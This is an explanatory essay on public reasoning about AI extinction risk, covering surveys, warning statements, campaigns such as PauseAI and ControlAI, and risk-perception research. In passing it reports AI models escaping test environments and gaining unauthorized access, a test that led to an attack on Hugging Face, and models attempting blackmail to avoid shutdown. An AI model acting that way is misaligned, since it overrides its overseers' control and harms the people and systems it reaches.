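# Can the public reason about the risk of human extinction from AI, and how does the framing of that risk change the response?

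## The question and how it came to matter

The risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence is the possibility that future AI systems, or people using them, will kill everyone on Earth. AI researchers argued about it for years, mostly among themselves. Since 2023, many of them have joined the heads of the largest AI companies in warning the public, and psychologists, pollsters and campaigners have been trying to find out how the public responds. They disagree on whether people with no technical training can judge an unprecedented danger. They also disagree on whether to describe it with a number or a story, alone or alongside the harms AI already causes, and as a threat to the listener or to the listener's grandchildren.

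Whether the public can reason about the risk is a separate question from how likely extinction is. Two people can both put the risk at 1% even if only one of them reasoned well.

### What reasoning about it would take

"Can the public reason about it?" bundles together several things that a person might do well or badly, one without the others.

To reason about the risk, people have to understand the claim, which is harder than it sounds because those who make it use the same few words for different outcomes. Strictly, an *extinction-level risk* is one that would kill every human being if it came about, but public discussion mixes this meaning with looser ones. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%. A day later, Lichtenberg's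 *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) gave the same range as Hinton's odds of an AI-driven "catastrophe". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean much less than extinction.

Researchers also blur the line between extinction and other outcomes. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked a Harvard audience how probable it was that AI would end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They adapted the wording from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Disempowerment could leave billions of people alive in a world run by machines. Someone who answers 30% may have either outcome in mind, and the answer doesn't show which.

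People also have to judge how probable human extinction is, how bad it would be, and how high it should rank among public problems. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, measured these beliefs separately in surveys in the United States and China. Separate measures are useful because a person may think extinction fairly likely and terrible, and still want the government to fix the hospitals first. Coleman and colleagues point out that people mostly judge risks from personal experience, emotion or imagination. These are of little help in judging extinction, which nobody has lived through.

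Someone who reasons about a risk should also change their view in response to good evidence but not bad evidence. Good evidence would bear on the questions that are still open. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the best-known book on the subject, lists three: how hard it is to give an AI system goals that match what people want (*alignment*), whether a system with the wrong goals could overpower humanity, and what governments and companies will do before anyone builds such a system. Lay people cannot settle these questions, and so far neither can experts. But lay people can notice that a warning comes from a company with something to sell, or that an AI model has broken out of a test environment, and decide how much weight to give that.

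Finally, what people do should bear some relation to what they say. Survey researchers measure *policy support* as agreement with a stated proposal, such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. The bill would forbid companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes humans at almost every mental task, and would temporarily pause advanced AI development. People who tell a pollster they favor the bill won't necessarily vote for a candidate because of it, give money or phone a representative, all of which take more effort or money than answering a survey.

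### Framing, and how to test for it

*Framing* is the choice of which aspects of a risk to stress, and in what words, with the facts held constant. A surgeon who says that nine in ten patients survive an operation reports the same fact as one who says that one in ten die. In the extinction debate, Axios observed, people inside an AI laboratory can use a 10% estimate as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside hear it roughly as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

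The wording of the question seems to influence specialists too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. For the same outcome caused by humans losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause such an outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first.

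The condition that the facts stay constant is easy to break. A message about chatbots that harm children and a message about human extinction describe different dangers. If more people respond to the one about children, that result is useful to a campaigner, but people may simply care more about that danger, however it is worded.

Researchers can measure a text's effect with a *survey experiment*, in which they randomly give people different texts or questions and compare the answers. Coleman and colleagues ran one with 1,000 Americans. They asked one group how likely human extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's very highest priority. The other group got the same question, but first answered a similar one about a risk that would kill everybody in a city of one million. Random assignment made the groups alike on average, so a clear gap between their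 answers had to come from thinking about the city. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group. They asked 89 people the same questions before and after a talk on AI and extinction, and they acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to report more worry afterward. Asking the same questions of people who didn't attend might have shown how much of the change was due to the event.

### Eighty million lives, on paper

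Any claim that the public weighs the risk badly needs some idea of what weighing it well would look like. The usual benchmark is *expected value*, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

Counted this way, the 1% risk is as bad as a disaster that is certain to kill 80 million people, and reducing it to 0.9% would be equivalent to saving 8 million lives. In a smaller example from Coleman and colleagues, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people (100 lives, in expectation) is better than certainly saving one. Including the people who would never be born raises the 80 million figure much further. Some philosophers therefore conclude that preventing extinction could be society's most important task, even if extinction is unlikely, so long as something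 can be done about it.

Plenty of people reject the sum, and they don't all reject it in the same direction.

One complaint is that the probability is a matter of judgment, because there are no past human extinctions from which to work out a rate. Multiplying it by 8 billion people produces a number that looks much firmer than the guess behind it. A probability of 10% gives 800 million lives, while 0.001% gives 80,000. Sensible people could hold either view, and the calculation doesn't help them resolve the disagreement. A related worry is that when the stakes are large enough, even a minute chance of disaster can outweigh certain help for people who are suffering today, which many see as a reason to distrust the method.

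Others think this calculation gives too little weight to extinction. A risk-averse person gives ruinous outcomes more weight than they would get from simple multiplication. Coleman and colleagues also mention a "lexical" precautionary principle, under which avoiding the catastrophe takes priority over any quantity of ordinary benefits. The term comes from dictionary order, in which every word starting with *a* comes before any word starting with *b*.

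People also disagree about how bad extinction would be, which is the value its probability is multiplied by. On some ethical theories, extinction is bad only because of the suffering it would cause, so a painless end would be no great loss. Others hold that it is among the worst things that could happen, since it would also wipe out everything humanity might still become. The calculation above counts deaths, but not suffering or the loss of humanity's future.

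Coleman and colleagues use expected value as a benchmark and do not suggest that ordinary people think that way. This seems the right use for it. Someone whose priorities differ from the expected value calculation may be confused or may hold one of the positions just described, and it is rarely possible to tell which from a survey answer alone.

### The warnings

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. According to a short preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes, the statement was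 brief because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct text might get them talking.

The sentence gives no probability, no account of how AI would kill anyone and no remedy, so readers can agree with it whether they think the chance is one in a thousand or expect to die of it. It persuades mainly by comparing AI with two dangers that everybody already took seriously. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, emphasized the comparison with pandemics, remarking that the public had not been thinking about them before COVID-19 either. He also called for action on the harms AI was already causing. Pollsters soon turned the sentence into a survey question, and by July 2023 YouGov had found that 70% of a sample of American voters agreed with it.

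*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times best seller. Yudkowsky and Soares went further than the signatories of 2023, who had asked for the risk to be made a priority. They predicted that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." They want an international treaty to stop the research. Kraus found their case vivid but unproven, and particularly doubted its central story, in which an AI starts a plague that lasts for years and nobody suspects a machine.

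The warning that reached the most people came on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, quoted him as saying that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still works there, replied that Coxon was right: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger personally estimated the chance at above 10% within the next decade and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Coxon's post drew 159 million views and Hubinger's 41 million, according to Newton (2026) in *The AI safety vibe shift*. In the week that followed, *AISN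 #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, described a surge of public attention to AI risk, which the heads of AI companies contributed to by calling for a slowdown themselves. Senator Ted Cruz, until then known mostly for wanting America to beat China in AI, called the risk "scary as hell".

Almost none of this was new. Hubinger had been posting such warnings for years. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, his post got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million. Lichtenberg offers two explanations for why people listened this time. The first is that by September 2026 most Americans already opposed having a data center built near them, which made them more receptive to a warning about AI companies. The second is that the post may have set off what the scholars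 Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*, in which a claim, whether true or false, comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep running into it. A third possible explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

It matters which of these is right. If the escapes moved people, the public was responding fairly sensibly to evidence. If the cause was anger about power bills, or seeing everyone else alarmed, that is much weaker evidence of good judgment. View counts can't settle the question because they don't measure how many people watched or whether anyone changed their mind.

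Many also suspected a sales pitch, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public and saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Coxon replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety led another public statement, this one about the risks that one company was taking. It has since gathered more than 1,000 signatures, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

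Observers draw different lessons from these events. Yudkowsky, Soares and their allies believe the public understands the danger when someone states it bluntly. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes them as betting that people are sick of messages smoothed by focus groups. Others believe people are bad at judging rare and enormous risks, and expect vague alarm to lead to what the journalist Taylor Lorenz, whose criticism of Coxon appeared in Fortune (2026), called "terrible policy". Still others would rather the public heard about lost jobs, bias, fraud and harm to children, because these problems already exist and governments can act on them now.

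## The view that the public understands the danger when told plainly

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) urged people who fear that AI will kill everyone to say so, loudly and often. He wrote the essay a few months before his book with Yudkowsky was published, and aimed it at colleagues, especially in Washington, who he thought were being cowardly. By courage he meant naming the danger that actually worries you, not speaking forcefully; a speaker can be polite and admit that others disagree. He approved of saying "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" if the speaker believes it, but objected to people who lie awake over superintelligence talking to a senator about terrorists and bioweapons instead.

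Two campaign groups hold much the same view. PauseAI's volunteers protest and lobby for a halt to the most advanced AI development, and its *Communication Strategy* forbids members from engaging in "tactical self-censorship". ControlAI, a nonprofit that briefs legislators one at a time, wants countries to prohibit superintelligence.

### The argument

The core claim is that if we build something smarter than ourselves and cannot control it, we may not survive. In the NPR report *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, Kaste called this "a pretty straightforward logical problem". The machine only has to be more capable than people and have a goal that conflicts with their survival, even if it hates no one and feels nothing.

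On this view, people need no technical training to judge the danger. They don't have to know how neural networks work, because the people who build them admit they don't know either. Amodei has said that researchers understand perhaps 3% of how these systems work. Most adults can see that it is reckless for companies to race to build a superior mind when they understand so little about it.

Soares also suggests asking doubters what they know that the Nobel laureates and the heads of the AI companies don't. This is an appeal to authority, and it may account for much of the persuasion. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, writes that when she simply tells a British politician that AI poses an extinction risk, the politician asks, "How so?" She gets further by handing over the 2023 extinction statement and letting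 them read the list of signatories. Relying on experts is sensible, and everyone does it with medicine, but someone who accepts the danger because Hinton does hasn't necessarily understood the argument for it.

Soares argues against softer messages in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the book's website, where he calls them "too clever by half". He says people are good at spotting when a speaker doesn't really care about an argument, and then they stop trusting the speaker. He also says softer messages lead to the wrong remedies, since a law against deepfakes does nothing to stop a superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead the public gently from smaller worries to extinction.

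Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to name the threat of extinction and demand rules strong enough to address it. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. Soares noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry. He thought this was a natural mistake, since people who expected everyone to die would not ask merely for annual reports. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares concedes that the episode fits both theories. He recalls saying at the time that a franker bill would be less likely to pass but would help the public conversation more, though he allows that this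 may be hindsight.

A PauseAI campaigner who commented on the essay described a more direct test. The campaigner used to think that people who joined over copyright or jobs would later come to care about extinction risk, much as some people go vegan for the climate and end up caring about animals. PauseAI got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, and nobody took it up. The campaigner now wants all messaging to lead with extinction, but admits not knowing why the artists ignored PauseAI.

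The last part of the argument concerns officials. Soares describes a dinner at which he encouraged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and that it might start within three years. If many officials privately think this and each supposes the others would laugh, frank talk could lead many of them to voice their concern. ControlAI's plan depends on this. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, says that the first ten or so supporters in the UK were the hardest to get, and that after 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues and the campaign spread with less effort.

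The allies disagree, however, about what the plain message is. PauseAI tells members to stress uncertainty and never to say that AI *will* take over. Its *Core Messaging and Talking Points* advises spokespeople not to "lead with science fiction" but to start with AI that writes emails and replaces customer service staff. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* says that most people first respond with "ridicule, denial and disbelief", and that the arguments are often very technical. It also makes the expected-value argument that even a 1% chance of extinction matters enormously. Soares thinks that arguing from a tiny chance of a huge disaster does damage. One commenter on his essay suggested that it might do so because people hear such pitches regularly and have learned to ignore them. Evidence that people respond to "This will probably kill you" is therefore not evidence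 that they respond to "this might kill you, and nobody knows", although both are plain statements.

### The chicken, the aircraft and the tiger cub

People who hold this view use everyday comparisons to make the danger intuitive, many of them from Hinton. According to *We Built the Tiger Cub. Now What?* (AQ, 2025), he suggests that anyone who wants to know what it's like not to be the smartest creature around should "ask a chicken". He has also challenged listeners to name a case of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

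The comparison is right that humans dominate other animals because of their brains, not their teeth, and that they do most of their harm without malice, because they want the land or the meat. But people are designing AI, whereas chickens didn't design humans. Kraus makes a similar point about the book's own comparison between AI training and evolution: no engineer could pause evolution, run clever tests and make changes. Hinton himself has proposed that companies engineer "maternal instincts" into AI so that it wants to protect people, as Fortune (2026) recounts. A mother is far smarter than her baby and still gets up at night when it cries, which is one answer to his challenge. The comparison also suggests a future of subjugation more than one of extinction, because humans breed chickens by the billion. The dodo would be a better example because humans drove it extinct.

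In the New York Times essay *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it think there is a 10% chance it will crash and kill everyone aboard. When Raskin described this scenario to the television anchor Lester Holt in an interview, Holt answered "Leave me at the gate!", according to a summary titled *Video Link*.

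Holt didn't need to know aerodynamics to say that. Passengers turn down risks they can't calculate, and governments require the makers of bridges, drugs and aircraft to show that their products are safe before the public uses them. NASA won't launch a crew if the chance of killing them is above 1 in 270 (*We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies), even though astronauts are volunteers. The public seems to want something similar for AI. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of Australians surveyed expected AI to meet aviation safety standards.

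The problem with the plane analogy is its 10% figure. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa objected the day after the essay appeared that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data, while the AI estimates are "just made-up numbers" (Giansiracusa (2023)). According to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, the estimates came from 738 people who had attended two academic AI conferences, and 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". They were not the engineers of a particular system, and the survey's wording could include disasters with survivors. A traveler who doesn't board also loses only a trip, while a society that gives up advanced AI may lose medicines. On the other hand, travelers can choose not to board, but nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that somebody else builds.

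Soares answers the complaint about made-up numbers by saying that disagreement among scientists is a bad sign here, because it means the field has come this far without understanding what it is making. No regulator would let an airline carry passengers if its engineers couldn't work out the chance of a crash. Being unable to work out the risk is a good reason to ground the plane, but it doesn't support the 10% figure.

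TechSpot reported that Hinton considers a tiger cub the best way to understand the danger "emotionally". The cub is cute, but he says you should worry unless you can be very sure it won't want to kill you when it's grown. The comparison corrects the common mistake of judging future AI by the chatbot on one's phone. One parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Hinton has since said, in a debate covered in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, that the cub "can already blackmail you", because language models have tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being switched off.

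Comparing AI to a tiger cub gives people a good reason not to be reassured by a harmless chatbot, but it doesn't show how the chatbot's successors will behave. People know what a tiger cub becomes because they have seen adult tigers. No one has seen a superintelligence, and experts dispute whether one would behave anything like a predator. A tiger also inherits its instincts, while developers shape an AI's behavior in training, however imperfectly.

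### What happened when they said it

The evidence for this view is mostly what its holders saw when they spoke frankly, though there is also a before-and-after survey of a Harvard audience. The early response to the book surprised Soares. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five praised it strongly. A sixth, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, wrote that he was skeptical that AI would lead to extinction but that this might be a failure of his imagination. The seventh had no time. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, whom they reached through a distant personal connection, also recommended the book.

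Soares reports that cold emails to very famous people got few replies, and that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but at the time none would do so in public. This record shows that some serious people will publicly endorse a blunt warning, which many of Soares's colleagues had doubted. It is weak evidence about the public, because people who agree to read an advance copy are unusual. Nobody sent a milder book to a similar group to see whether it would have done better.

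More endorsements followed publication. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book at a congressional hearing in January 2026, according to MIRI (2026). This is weak evidence that the book persuades people, because Sherman was already giving speeches about such dangers in 2007. At the end of a debate that included Soares, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson called for a treaty to ban superintelligence, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).

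ControlAI has better evidence, because its campaign tested a prediction made by skeptics. When García Martínez and her colleagues first showed their campaign statement to staffers and members of Parliament, they heard that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By mid-May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers they had briefed had signed. A year later, 125 lawmakers had signed, and about 48.5% of those who were not already supporters signed after a meeting, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. This analysis compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and ranks it among the fastest. Members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote it, and they declare the conflict of interest.

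The prediction was wrong, but the signatures are weaker evidence than they seem. In the statement the lawmakers signed, the word "extinction" appears only in a sentence reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have called the risk a priority. The signatory then asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it had already promised. A politician who puts the chance of extinction near zero could honestly sign this. These lawmakers had also agreed to a meeting, often of 45 minutes, with someone who could answer their questions, which few voters will ever have.

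*What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to search for statements about AI by members of the US Congress, and found no substantial quotes from 151 of them. Awareness of AGI, roughly meaning AI as capable as people at most mental work, was "not widespread". The silence could reflect hidden worry, as Soares might argue, or it could reflect indifference.

A commenter on Soares's essay offered a rival explanation for the officials who did speak up, arguing that Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had already surprised him with their openness in the summer of 2023, and that blunt people were often the ones who showed Congress the alarming demonstrations. Events since then have made the two explanations harder to separate. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus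 through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions in September 2026, after one of its tests led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. García Martínez attributes part of her success to deepfakes and the visible pace of AI.

### Easy to grasp, and possibly wrong

A claim can be easy to understand and still be false. For centuries, educated people thought it obvious that a heavy stone falls faster than a light one. The short claim about AI rests on a longer technical argument, which Kraus sets out. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, as a chess engine defends its queen. They argue that training doesn't reliably determine which goals, just as evolution favored survival and produced people who crave ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals, in their view, would have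 little reason to keep humans around.

Each step has its critics. Kraus suggests that today's AI could help researchers align the next generation, which could help with the one after, while cheap models check the stronger ones' memories and emails for signs of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust. They add that tests on systems too weak to kill everyone are a poor guide to systems that could, just as tests on Earth are a poor guide to how a spacecraft will perform near Mars. Kraus doesn't see why there should be such a sharp break between the weaker systems and the dangerous ones. Whether everyone dies may depend on who is right, but someone persuaded by the tiger cub comparison has no way to judge this exchange.

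Soares replies that the public doesn't have to. He says experts who argue over whether the risk is 25% or 90% lose sight of their agreement that companies are trying to build superintelligence "with very little idea of what they're doing". It seems right that people can object to a gamble without knowing the odds, but this supports a more modest conclusion than the one in the book's title. It is a reason to make developers prove that their systems are safe before they build them, and people could accept it while thinking that extinction is unlikely. Another commenter, who doesn't believe that everyone would die, concluded roughly that people should work out which claim they do have the courage to defend and state it plainly.

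Seeing that something is reckless also doesn't tell people how to stop it. A commenter who leaned toward the 25% end would not say simply that the race "should stop", because some ways of stopping it could make matters much worse. The commenter compared this to the Iranian leftists who had a point when they said that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and had to end, though a great deal depended on how it ended.

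## The view that people misjudge rare and enormous risks

For half a century, psychologists have tested how people judge danger, and their results are the main reason to doubt that explaining a risk plainly is enough for people to judge it well. Some scholars draw strong conclusions from this research, including Sunstein (2001), who argued in *The Laws of Fear* that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible policy "will follow statistical evidence, not ordinary people."

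Everyone, however intelligent, judges danger partly by mental shortcuts, which psychologists call *heuristics*. These work well enough for dogs, ladders and icy roads, but they produce systematic errors, or *biases*, when a danger is very unlikely, very large or without precedent. Extinction from AI has no precedent and would be as large as a disaster can be. Experts disagree about whether it is also very unlikely.

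### What frightens people and what comes to mind

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how controllable, familiar and deadly each one was. Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the differences between hazards. People felt the most dread about dangers that they couldn't control, hadn't chosen and thought might kill many at once. Unfamiliarity was greatest for dangers that were new, invisible and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both. When members of the League of Women Voters and a group of college students ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, both groups put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. The League's members ranked X-rays 22nd, and the experts ranked them 7th.

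The experts' rankings closely followed yearly deaths, but they could be wrong, because past deaths are a poor guide to a technology whose worst accident may not have happened yet. Dread does seem to affect people's judgment, though, even when they have the figures. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study in which people supported more nuclear power when they saw its calculated risks without knowing which technology the numbers described. Researchers couldn't run quite the same test on AI, because there are no comparable figures for its risks.

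Anger adds to people's fear of a risk. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared nuclear waste, which people can blame on somebody, with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. Even when the stated risk was the same, people saw the waste as a much greater threat and were more willing to act against it. Sunstein (2002) reports in *Probability Neglect* that the outrage made about as much difference as a 4,000-fold change in the risk itself.

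People can also be unmoved by an unfamiliar danger, because they judge how common something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this *availability heuristic* in 1973. They asked people whether certain letters, including R, appear more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All the letters they picked are more common in third place, but words that start with R, such as "rope", come to mind faster than words with R in third place, such as "park". Of the 152 people, 105 chose first place for most of the letters.

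The same shortcut distorts ideas about death. People in a later study thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. Yudkowsky (2008) explains in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* that such errors closely matched what newspapers reported. Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares.

Yudkowsky's best example of how availability affects judgments of rare disasters is flooding. People on flood plains refuse insurance even when the government heavily subsidizes it, apparently because they take the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams can increase the average yearly damage, because they stop the small floods, people feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the occasional big flood then destroys much more. Since nobody remembers an extinction, Yudkowsky thinks people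 may underestimate the chance of one. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, mention a similar argument about new and rare catastrophes in general. If people judge AI the same way, they may assume that the failures they have seen for years, such as chatbots inventing facts, are about the worst it can cause.

### When the odds stop mattering

*Probability neglect* means reacting to how bad an outcome is while ignoring how likely it is. Sunstein argues that it is strongest when an outcome arouses intense feeling, and his clearest evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked some people to imagine an experiment with a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others to imagine one with a chance of losing $20. Everyone then said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median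 answers were:

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay fairly close to the expected loss of $19.80 to avoid a 99% chance of losing $20. But they would pay less than 50% more to avoid a 99% chance of the shock than to avoid a 1% chance of it.

Sunstein looked for the same pattern in a real policy problem, arsenic in drinking water. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk of either one in a million or one in 100,000. Some read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. The tenfold higher risk raised the average payment from about $71 to $194 among students who read the plain description, and from $133 to $241 among those who read the gruesome one. The second rise is proportionally smaller, as he had predicted, but with so few students the difference could easily be due to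 chance.

People also struggle to tell small probabilities apart when they have no strong feelings about the outcome. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) asked people about the risk of a serious accident at a chemical plant. Some read that the chance was 1 in 100,000, others 1 in a million, and others 1 in 10 million. The three groups would pay about the same for insurance on average, although the highest risk was 100 times the lowest. People could judge which plants were safer only when given fairly rich context, such as comparisons with the risk of dying in a car accident. On this evidence, a campaigner who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 10,000 and a skeptic who puts it at 1 in a million will leave much the same impression unless they explain what such numbers mean.

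Part of the reason is that people tend to sort dangers into safe and unsafe. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) cites a laboratory experiment in which many people bid nothing for insurance against an unlikely loss. Sunstein adds that once the chance passes a certain level, people will pay far more than the insurance is worth. When researchers told people that the chance of dying on a single car trip was 0.00000025, or one in four million, 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt.

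That's a defensible choice for one trip, but over 40,000 trips the chance of dying adds up to about 1%. Similarly, a 0.1% chance of extinction each year sounds tiny, but it adds up to almost 10% over a century.

### Numbers too large to feel

*Scope insensitivity* is caring little more about a harm when it has many times more victims. In the standard experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much extra tax they would pay for nets that stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. People who read that 2,000 birds died each year would pay $80 on average. The average was $78 for 20,000 birds and $88 for 200,000.

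People are slightly more sensitive to the number of deaths when the victims are human. Yudkowsky describes a study of chlorinated drinking water in which people were willing to pay four times as much when the number of deaths was 600 times higher.

The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and decide how much to pay based on how the picture makes them feel. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) contrasts this with valuing by calculation, in which every additional bird counts. Losing the eight billion people in an expected value calculation may therefore feel hardly worse than losing one million. The Nobel-winning biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi said that he would risk his life for one man he saw suffering, but could not multiply that man's suffering by a hundred million.

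People also underestimate exponential growth. Wagenaar and Sagaria, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), showed people a pollution index that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years and asked what it would be five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is around 22,000. Most people guessed less than a tenth of that.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think this is one reason warnings about AI fail. Many of the warnings depend on AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which build better ones still, and this seems unrealistic to people who underestimate compounding. Trippenbach and colleagues add that highly educated people make this mistake too, even when they know about it. But expecting gradual AI progress is a mistake only if progress compounds for long enough. If it runs into limits, people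 who expected gradual progress will be right, whatever their reasons.

### Neglect or panic

These biases lead to opposite predictions. Someone who can't recall an extinction and rounds small chances down to zero would be likely to ignore the warnings, while someone who dreads new technology and pays no attention to odds would be likely to panic. Psychologists may be able to explain either reaction after the fact, but that doesn't yet tell us which to expect.

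Both may happen at once, in different people. If people see a risk as either safe or unsafe, a public with a moderate average level of concern might contain few moderately concerned people. A person might also switch suddenly from one view to the other after frightening news, even if the actual risk had barely changed.

Sunstein thinks people's reaction to a rare risk depends mainly on whether they can picture the worst case. In one study, people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, including terrorism. The word "terrorism" brings an image to mind, and people think about that image instead of the odds.

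It is hard to say whether AI has such an image. Trippenbach and colleagues think it mostly doesn't. They contrast it with nuclear war, which people in 1983 could picture because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and because millions of them had lived through the bombing of other cities. For AI, people have the *Terminator* films instead. Yudkowsky complains that journalists bring these up as if they had happened, which would make people too ready to believe in killer robots. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that the films make the subject seem like a superhero plot. So people do have an image of AI risk, but they may treat it as entertainment.

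Blame is more clearly a reason to expect alarm. AI resembles nuclear waste more than radon, because particular companies are building it and some of their own employees accuse them of recklessness. Sandman's results suggest this would make people more worried about AI than about a natural danger of the same size, such as an asteroid.

Calling the reaction panic also assumes the danger is small. In the electric-shock experiment, people overreacted to a 1% chance of a shock but reacted only slightly more to a 99% chance. A public that ignores the odds will probably demand too much precaution if the true chance of extinction is one in a million, but if it is 10%, treating it as zero is more dangerous than overreacting.

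Sunstein makes an exception that fits AI fairly well. He writes that when nobody can assign a probability, people may do well to concentrate on the worst case. He means the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Experts' estimates for AI differ so widely that a person could fairly say there is no probability to neglect. But maximin would rule out far too much, because someone can imagine a fatal worst case for almost any new technology.

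A survey experiment could settle part of this by randomly telling people that the chance of extinction is 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and comparing how much they would give up to reduce it. If people are rounding the risk down, most will offer little at every level, but if they are panicking, they will offer a lot even at 0.1%. Only people who take the probability into account will offer more as it rises. Researchers could also track whether the alarm lasts. More people buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, and then the number falls steadily as memories fade. If the alarm of September 2026 also fades while the evidence stays the same, that would suggest that much of the alarm came from availability.

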